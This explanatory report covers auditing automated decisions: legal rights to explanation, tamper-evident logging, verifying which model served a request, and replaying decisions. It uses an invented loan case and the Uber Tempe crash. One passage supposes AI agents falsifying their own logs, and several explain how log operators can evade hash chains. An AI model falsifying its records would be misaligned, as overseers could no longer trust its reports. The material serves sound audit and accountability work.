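That court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the value the firm had assigned to CK for each one, the ranges within which different data received the same value, and the mathematical formula. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

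Dun & Bradstreet had given CK information indicating that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court feared that the right to an explanation would be worthless if firms could give a false one without anyone noticing.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the firm used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, because its purpose is to help her challenge the decision.

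For that reason, the Court said, a firm can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Most people couldn't use either to work out what to dispute. But the firm must still explain the system, however complicated it is. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is called a *counterfactual explanation*. For instance, the applicant in the loan case might learn that the bank would have accepted her with €2,300 of debt instead of €13,500. She would then know that the outdated car loan was worth disputing.

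Under the judgment, if the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch between CK's two assessments, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain how it had reached the actual result and why that differed from the one it had given her. A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data, which they can check for errors such as the car loan.

The Court did not make the expert's list a minimum that every firm must disclose, so a person has a weaker check than the Vienna court wanted. She can see her data and read an explanation she understands, but she may be unable to confirm that it describes what the system did. An authority, a court or an auditor with more access may have to do that for her.

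### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's objection was partly legitimate, since the GDPR says that the right of access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets. But it also says that protecting those rights should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. The expert's list raised a similar privacy problem, because other people's scores are their personal data.

The Court ruled that a firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and may order full or partial disclosure to the affected person. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, because each case requires its own assessment.

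In the loan case, the software company might refuse to release its scoring model's formula. Under this procedure, a data protection authority could examine the formula in confidence, check that debt affected the score as the bank described, and let the applicant see a plain explanation but not the formula. The authority would need staff who could understand the model, or money to hire them.

The procedure can also be slow. The Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The European judgment came more than five years later, in February 2025, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Few firms would keep detailed logs for that long unless told to.

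### The new right in the AI Act

The bank could also argue that the right CK relied on doesn't apply to the loan applicant, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing and a loan officer made this one. The officer's 19-second review would be weak support for that argument, but the applicant might need a court to reject it.

Article 86 of the AI Act could help her. As quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The accompanying recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a brief human confirmation shouldn't remove the right. The deployer, here the bank, must provide the explanation, so she wouldn't have to find out who built the model. The article covers decisions that significantly affect people and involve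 the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. No court ruling comparable to the one in CK's case has yet settled how much detail that requires.

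It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, so on paper the article has applied since that date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk are in the postponed part, which starts on 2 December 2027. A bank could plausibly argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before then, and the Omnibus doesn't expressly settle the point.

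The transitional rule for older systems might let the bank avoid the duty even after December 2027, if it keeps using the same scoring model. A person refused a loan in September 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR and citing Article 86 as a second ground.

### What regulators can compel

A regulator can demand much more than an applicant. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs from the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and from any *processor* that handles it for the controller. In the loan case, the authority could trace the record from the bank to the software company and the cloud host. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy, which weakens the argument that disclosure to them would expose a trade secret.

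The Omnibus lets officials from the EU's AI Office enter business premises during an inspection, copy and seal records, and question staff. The office can order a firm to provide access to its AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors to help. If a firm resists, the office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover.

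These powers cover only some systems. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the AI Office supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or group supplies both the model and the system. National authorities would normally supervise a bank's conventional scoring model, but several countries had not yet appointed these authorities when the Forum published its account.

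### Evidence from the other side in court

People who sue can also ask a court to order the other side to hand over evidence. In the United States this is called *discovery*. Two recent cases show how much it can depend on who holds the data and who selects it.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

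To judge the system's part in such a crash, investigators need to know what the car detected and did in the seconds before impact. The manufacturer can usually retrieve and interpret that record much more easily than the victims can. The victims' expert may be able to examine equipment in the car, but the loan applicant has no device to examine because every copy of her record is on some company's server.

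In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence more than supported it.

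Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, and its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that month. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

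### Twenty million conversations

The second case is a group of copyright lawsuits that the *New York Times*, other news organisations and authors brought against OpenAI over its use of their work to train its models. The plaintiffs wanted records of what ChatGPT had written for its users. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

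OpenAI objected that the order gave too little weight to its users' privacy. It offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was still at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

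The courts accepted that users had a privacy interest but considered it sufficiently protected. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: the order covered 20 million conversations out of tens of billions, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the parties could do with the material. Wang also thought conversations without any of the plaintiffs' content could be relevant, because OpenAI was relying on fair use, a defence that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

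That reasoning makes sense for auditing as well. Suppose OpenAI's search had produced 2,000 conversations containing passages from news articles. The plaintiffs could have read them, but they couldn't have checked whether the search had missed others, such as conversations where a few words of a passage were changed. With the full sample, they can run their own searches and calculate a rate, which in this example would be one conversation in 10,000. OpenAI can use the same sample to argue that such copying is rare. Whether the rate holds for ChatGPT as a whole depends on how the company drew the sample.

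The privacy safeguards also have limits. People type personal details into their conversations, and software that removes names and addresses may miss an unusual illness or a description of a family dispute. The protective order matters because it still applies when the software misses these details.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and news articles. Later logs could have made the copying look rarer than it had been before the filter.

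## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

An auditor who has obtained the bank's records still has to check whether they match what happened. Someone may have changed or deleted entries after the system wrote them. The system may never have logged an event, perhaps because the logging program had crashed. An entry may also have been false from the start, such as one naming scoring model 4.2 when the supplier was still running 4.1.

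The outdated car loan in the invented case is none of these, because the bank's copy of the bureau's file is a true record of what the model received. If a well-meaning employee corrected the copy to show €2,300 of debt, they would destroy the evidence of the error.

### How a hash chain works

Hashes can expose changes to a log as well as hide personal data. In a *hash chain*, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues start their chain with the fixed word "GENESIS". *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces this old technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

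The invented example below uses a toy hash that readers can check by hand. Starting from 1, each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. After the applicant complains, someone at the bank changes her score from 541 to 521, which hides that she would have passed under the old cut-off of 540.

| Entry | Original number | Stored hash | Number after the edit | Recomputed hash |
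|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New cut-off | 560 | 7 × 1 + 560 = 567 | 560 | 567 |
| 2. Score in case L-2291 | 541 | 7 × 567 + 541 = 4,510, so 510 | 521 | 7 × 567 + 521 = 4,490, so 490 |
| 3. Seconds of review | 19 | 7 × 510 + 19 = 3,589, so 589 | 19 | 7 × 490 + 19 = 3,449, so 449 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 490 for the second entry, where the log has 510, and 449 for the third, where the log has 589, although nobody changed the third entry. Replacing the stored 510 with 490 wouldn't hide the edit, because the program computed 589 from 510. The auditor would also detect it if someone deleted the second entry, because the third would then give 988.

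Someone could easily alter the record without changing the toy hash, because a score of 1,541 gives the same last three digits as 541. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

### What the chain misses

Anyone who controls the whole log can do the same arithmetic as the auditor, so the employee can write 521, 490 and 449 into the file and make the chain consistent again. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about a small open-source logger for AI agents, gives the example of an operator who deletes a day of embarrassing records and reseals the rest. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, reports the same weakness in that system's log. The chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without full access, but an administrator could rewrite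 it.

Cutting off the end is even easier, because it requires no recalculation. If the bank deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and the log looks like one that stopped earlier. To detect the deletion, an auditor needs to know from another source how long the log should be. This qualifies the claim by Ojewale and colleagues that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log.

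Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 synthetic events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, and in each test the chain exposed every change except the one to the final entry, which had no later entry to check it against. They also tried a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. The chain detected none of the ten forks, because each version was valid on its own.

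If the program doesn't log an event, the record shows no gap, because the next entry links to the last one written. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission either, because the program only numbers the entries it writes.

### Evidence the operator can't change

A *witness* can detect rewriting and truncation. This is someone outside the bank who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash, without ever seeing the applicant's data. Suppose a witness receives "3 entries, 589" at midnight on 14 September. If the bank later changes the score and reseals the chain, the last hash will be 449 instead of 589. If it cuts off the final entry, the count will be 2 instead of 3.

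A witness has to be independent of the operator to convince anyone else. If the parties agree in advance whom to trust, they can use a timestamping service or a public log that someone else runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who compare these options, prefer a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, for disputes between organisations with no such agreement. From measured processing and assumed prices, they estimate that storing one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a day and records each as one event would take 100 days to reach 100,000 events, so cost is no obstacle on the cheaper network.

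The interval between deposits matters more, because an employee could rewrite an entry unnoticed until the next deposit. At that lender, a batch of 100 decisions takes about 48 minutes of an eight-hour day to fill. An operator could also delay deposits deliberately, so somebody has to watch for late ones. A witness that holds only hashes can't restore a file that the bank has lost.

A *Merkle tree* lets someone check one entry without seeing the others. The program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the *root*, remains. For 1,000 decisions, that takes ten rounds. To prove that case L-2291 is in the tree, the bank gives the applicant her record and ten hashes, about 320 bytes. She uses them to compute the root and compares it with the one the witness holds. The proof grows very slowly with the log. *Right to History* (2026),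 which proposes such logs for AI agents, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. A related proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's entries, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, has used both kinds of proof for years.

In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, adding a Merkle tree exposed every edit and deletion, including those at the end of the log, but forks still went undetected. A bank that controls the tree can rebuild it as easily as a chain, so someone outside the bank still needs a copy of the root. The bank could print the latest root in every refusal letter, so that thousands of applicants would have copies it couldn't change.

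*Digital signatures* show who wrote an entry. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't forge a signed entry, but the bank holds its own key and can sign a rewritten log. A method by Schneier and Kelsey, which *NovaFabric* also cites, protects older entries on a computer that an intruder later takes over. The logger keeps replacing its key and destroying the old ones, so a stolen key can't be used to forge earlier entries, as long as the operator has actually destroyed the old keys.

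The log should also sit in storage that the recorded system can't alter. This matters most for AI agents, which could otherwise falsify their own logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest databases that accept new entries but prevent changes for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. However, an intruder who controls the system can still send false entries, because the storage keeps whatever it receives.

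### Looking for events that nobody logged

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it. They suggest that special hardware could one day confirm that every action passed through an unmodified recording program, but for now an auditor has to look for missing events in other ways.

Sampling entries from the log can't reveal missing ones, so the most useful test starts with a list of events that the bank's logging program didn't produce, such as the credit bureau's own record of each time the bank fetched a file. The auditor draws 100 of these events at random and looks for each in the bank's log.

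Suppose all 100 are there. If a share *p* of the events on the bureau's list were missing from the log, the chance of drawing 100 in a row that are present would be (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The 95% upper bound on the missing share is therefore about 3%. If more than that were missing, fewer than one in twenty samples of 100 would have no missing events. At a lender with 1,000 applications a day, up to about 30 decisions a day could still be unlogged. With no missing events, a sample of 300 lowers the bound to 1%, and a sample of 3,000 lowers it to 0.1%. If one of the 100 events is missing, the bound rises to about 4.7%.

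The calculation assumes that every event had the same chance of selection. That isn't true if the bank picks the sample or if the auditor takes all 100 events from one afternoon. The bank also shouldn't see the list in advance, because it could then add the missing entries. A witness's earlier counts and hashes would help expose any entries the bank backdated.

The independent list can have the same gap as the log. If the bank rejects some applicants for their age or address before it contacts the bureau, those refusals will be missing from both, even if the two match perfectly. The auditor could look for them in a different source, such as the web server's record of submitted forms.

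Missing entries may also be concentrated in one place. If a branch that handles 2% of applications has logged nothing for months, a random sample of 100 applications has about a 13% chance of missing that branch entirely, so it's better to sample each branch separately. Random sampling is even less likely to detect someone removing a few awkward cases. If one decision in 1,000 is missing from the record, a sample of 100 decisions has less than a 10% chance of including one. Complaints are a good additional source of cases to check because they come from the people whose records someone might want to remove.

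### Fixing the rules before the dispute

A hash can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. To check that, the auditor has to compare the entry with other evidence, such as the bureau's copy of the file it sent. For the rules and models behind a decision, the bank can create such evidence in advance with a *commitment*, which binds the bank to a fact without revealing the fact.

Suppose the bank wants to keep its cut-off secret from competitors. On 24 August it joins the cut-off, 560, to a long random number, hashes the result and sends the hash to a witness. In November it shows both numbers to the auditor, who recomputes the hash. The bank can't claim that the cut-off was 540, because it has no way to find another pair of numbers with the same hash. The random number keeps competitors from guessing the cut-off, just as it would protect a hashed income.

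The bank could commit to the scoring model, the lending policy and the letter-writing instructions in the same way. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies the idea to companies that sell access to language models. The company publishes a single commitment to its model's weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing words. It then can't substitute different hidden instructions when someone complains about an answer.

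A commitment establishes which rule the bank had fixed, but the bank might have applied a different one. For a conventional scoring model, an auditor with access can easily check this by running the committed model on the recorded input and seeing whether it returns 541. The refusal letter is harder to check because a language model wrote it.

### Checking which model wrote the text

A log can be wrong about the language model because a supplier cheated or made a mistake. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a test for model substitution, observes that the price gap between flagship and budget models tempts resellers to silently replace one with the other. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with no sign of dishonesty, in which a bug at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, kept its service from choosing the most likely words and went undetected for weeks. Any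 log of the intended settings during that time would have been false.

Outsiders who see only the text have the least evidence about which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tests methods for detecting model substitution against suppliers who try to evade them, for example by substituting the model in only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests that went to another model. Such methods can show that a service is unreliable, but not which model wrote a particular letter.

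An auditor who has the model's weights can run the model again and compare the new output with the recorded one. The two often differ even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes how to remove these differences by controlling the hardware and software, so that checking whether the outputs are identical can settle a dispute.

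Karvonen and colleagues accept the differences and measure them. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and usually choose each one partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. If the auditor reruns the model with the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens match. The method then scores how far each remaining token is from the one the auditor's copy would have chosen. Within 300 tokens, it almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

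The bank would therefore have to add the seed to its decision record, and the supplier would have to let the bank set one. One refusal letter may be too short for a reliable result, but a few dozen from the same week could show whether the supplier was running the model it named. If the weights are secret, only the supplier can run this check.

### Cryptographic proofs

Newer methods let the supplier prove which model it ran without handing over the weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it then produces a mathematical proof that the committed model turns the given prompt into that output. Anthropic released an open-source prototype called FlashProve in November 2026, and two other systems appeared the same month. The table gives the reported overhead.

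| System | Cost of producing a proof | Size of a proof | Time to check it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, with a 400-billion-parameter model | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) |
| Sable, with models of 30 to 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the computing time; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | 106 to 477 MiB | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core | Solberg (2026), in *Sable* |
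| FlashProve-Next, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB | About 10 milliseconds | Song |

The overheads aren't directly comparable, because each developer measured against a different baseline, but progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second from the same model.

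Both FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. Most services run the ordinary version, which produces different text. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An auditor therefore can't get exact proofs of letters that the ordinary version produced last year. The supplier has to run the provable version from the start and accept some loss of accuracy.

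The systems also differ in what they prove. Solberg, who developed Sable, points out that FlashProve checks only one token by default, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as complete. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't cover random word choice, which the bank's letters use. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

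Other designs save work by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove one. Its proof reveals only the values along a path through the network. FlashProve-Next checks random blocks of the ordinary model's computation, so the supplier doesn't have to switch to whole-number arithmetic. But at its default settings, a supplier could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song, who developed FlashProve-Next, is an independent researcher, and nobody else appears to have tested the system yet.

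Some chips can instead certify which program they ran, which avoids most of this overhead. Song objects that this shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and depends on the security of its keys and firmware.

The price of a proof is no longer the main obstacle for a bank that uses an open model. If the bank sent 1,000 letters a day and each used 4,096 tokens, including the instructions and lending policy, Sable's proofs would cost about $64 a day. Each day's proofs would take up about 141 gigabytes, some 20 times as much as a year of full decision records. The bank could keep proofs for a random sample of letters, but someone else would have to choose the sample after the bank had written them. A valid proof would confirm only that the named model wrote the letter from the recorded prompt. The proof would still be valid if the prompt listed a car loan that the applicant had repaid in April.

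## Reconstructing a single decision

An auditor who trusts the bank's records can use them to work out why the bank refused the applicant. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the time. The auditor chooses the moment to reconstruct, here 10:42 on 14 September 2026, when the scoring model returned 541.
2. Assemble the context as it stood at that moment. This includes the saved copy of the bureau's file, which lists the car loan, and version 4.2 of the scoring model, even if both have since changed.
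3. Put the events in order. The bureau's clock may disagree with the bank's, so the auditor looks for an event in both logs, such as the request for the file, and uses it to align them.
4. Compare the decision with the rules in force. The cut-off was 560 that day, so the refusal followed the bank's rules.
5. List the rival causes. In this case they include the outdated car loan, the higher cut-off, the short credit history and the officer's quick review.
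6. Test these causes by *replay*, which means running the system again on the recorded context, either unchanged or with one element altered.

The scoring model in the loan case always gives the same score for the same input, which makes replay easy. The auditor first runs the recorded input unchanged. If the result isn't 541, the record has the wrong model or lacks an input, and the auditor has to find out which before testing anything else. If the result is 541, the auditor removes the car loan from the input and runs the model again, and the score rises to 566.

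| Bureau's file | Score | With the old cut-off of 540 | With the new cut-off of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the repaid car loan | 541 | Accept | Refuse |
| Corrected | 566 | Accept | Accept |

The bank would have accepted her if the bureau had corrected its file, or if the manager had left the cut-off at 540. The refusal depended on both the uncorrected file and the raised cut-off, so replay can't single out either as the real cause. A longer credit history might also have led the bank to accept her. To decide which cause matters, the auditor has to check the rules. The bank was free to raise its cut-off if it followed its own approval procedure, and her credit history really was short. But nobody should have counted a debt she had already repaid, so the error to correct is in the bureau's file.

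### Why the order of events doesn't show cause

An audit trail records the order of events, but as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, working out causes and responsibility still takes judgement and knowledge of the context. In the loan case, the bank raised the cut-off three weeks before the refusal and fetched the bureau's file one minute before it. Someone who read only the trail might blame the file because it came last, but the replay shows that the refusal depended on both the file and the higher cut-off.

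They also describe an imagined health system that introduces an assistant to draft doctors' visit summaries and follow-up plans. Several months later, safety staff notice a cluster of patients with abnormal test results who received late follow-up. In many of these cases, the doctor had used the assistant. The assistant may have left out recommendations, and the order of events fits this. But if doctors used the assistant for 80% of all visits, it would turn up in about 80% of the late cases even if it had no effect.

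Investigators would need to compare the rate of delays with and without the assistant and check which version and templates were active at each visit. They would also want to know how often doctors accepted a draft with few edits. A higher rate of delays with the assistant wouldn't prove that the assistant caused them, because the busiest clinics might have adopted it first.

### The crash in Tempe

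Investigators of a fatal crash in 2018 combined a detailed log with other evidence. On the evening of 18 March, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

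The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained Uber's data for the whole trip. The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the woman | Software's prediction or action |
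|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
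| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, with braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the fault lay in what the software did with the data. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore couldn't calculate that she was crossing the road, and predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

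The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, couldn't have prevented the collision. The software was designed to respond in that situation by giving an alert and slowing the car gradually, without braking fully to reduce the force of the impact.

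The log also shows how easily someone could mistake sequence for cause. The software planned to slow the car 3.6 seconds before impact because the route turned right at the next junction. It had not yet placed any object in the car's lane. By 1.5 seconds before impact, the car had begun to slow, just as the software first placed an object partly in its lane, so it looks as though the car was reacting to the woman.

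Some figures changed during the investigation. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a database entry on the NTSB's early findings, puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final report puts them at 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. Because of a slight communication delay, it leaves unclear whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

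### What the driving log couldn't show

A driver could probably have seen the woman well before she appears in the video from the car's forward-facing cameras, which shows her only about two seconds before impact. Police tested visibility four days later, at the same time of night. One officer drove the same car slowly towards another, who wore similar dark clothing and held a bicycle. The driver could see the other officer from 637 feet away, whereas the software first detected the woman at about 350 feet. The driver knew where to look, so the test was easier than ordinary driving, but the difference between the two distances is large. NTSB investigators who visited the site also found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the video.

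The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. Other records contradicted her. The tablet had logged no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console from six seconds before impact until about one second before. She had looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The police obtained streaming service records showing that her account had played a television programme throughout the trip.

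The investigators used interviews and Uber's documents to learn why the operator had so little supervision. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, saying that a new tablet simplified the second operator's job and that the change let it test more cars. It had no manager responsible solely for safety. In less than a year, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, but admitted it seldom checked the video from inside its cars. Operators also told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians, so they knew about a hazard that the software's designers had left out.

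Two simulations tested what might have prevented the crash. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was driving. In one simulation, Volvo switched that braking on and tested 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results suggest that switching off the braking mattered, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

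Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version differed from the original in more than one way, so the result shows that the changes together would have worked, but not which of them was essential. Both companies were also testing their own products.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against operators becoming inattentive. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings don't determine legal responsibility. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports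 as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages.

The law can require a much less detailed driving record than Uber's. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically, requires a recorder that stores the time of certain events, including the system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. Such a record helps establish whether the person or the system was driving. It doesn't have to include the changing classifications and predicted paths that explained the software's behaviour in Tempe.

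### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Replay is harder when a language model makes or influences the decision, because its output usually varies between runs. The output often varies even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token and the same prompt should produce the same text.

The evidence comes from an experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025 and which Karvonen and colleagues cite. The lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

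The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Then (1,230 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,230, because 1,234 rounds down to 1,230 both times. But 1,230 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,240, because 1,238 rounds up. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference like this can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

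A server running a language model processes several users' requests together as a *batch*, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab found that this explains the changing order when a model generates text, rather than the common explanation that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably. The reply to one prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. A bank that rents a model wouldn't normally know how busy the supplier's server was, so it couldn't include that in its decision record.

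The lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved version. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for the lab's version. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

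Repeatable software helps reconstruct an old decision only if the bank was already using it at the time. An auditor who switches it on later will get the same reply every time, but it may not be the reply the applicant received. To reproduce the original reply, the auditor may also need the same type of chip and the same software version.

If an agent sent emails or changed files, a replay shouldn't do so again, so the auditor has to supply the saved tool results instead of letting the agent use the tools. If the agent makes a request during the replay that it didn't make the first time, the record has no result for it, and the auditor has to invent one or stop.

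### Counting outcomes over many replays

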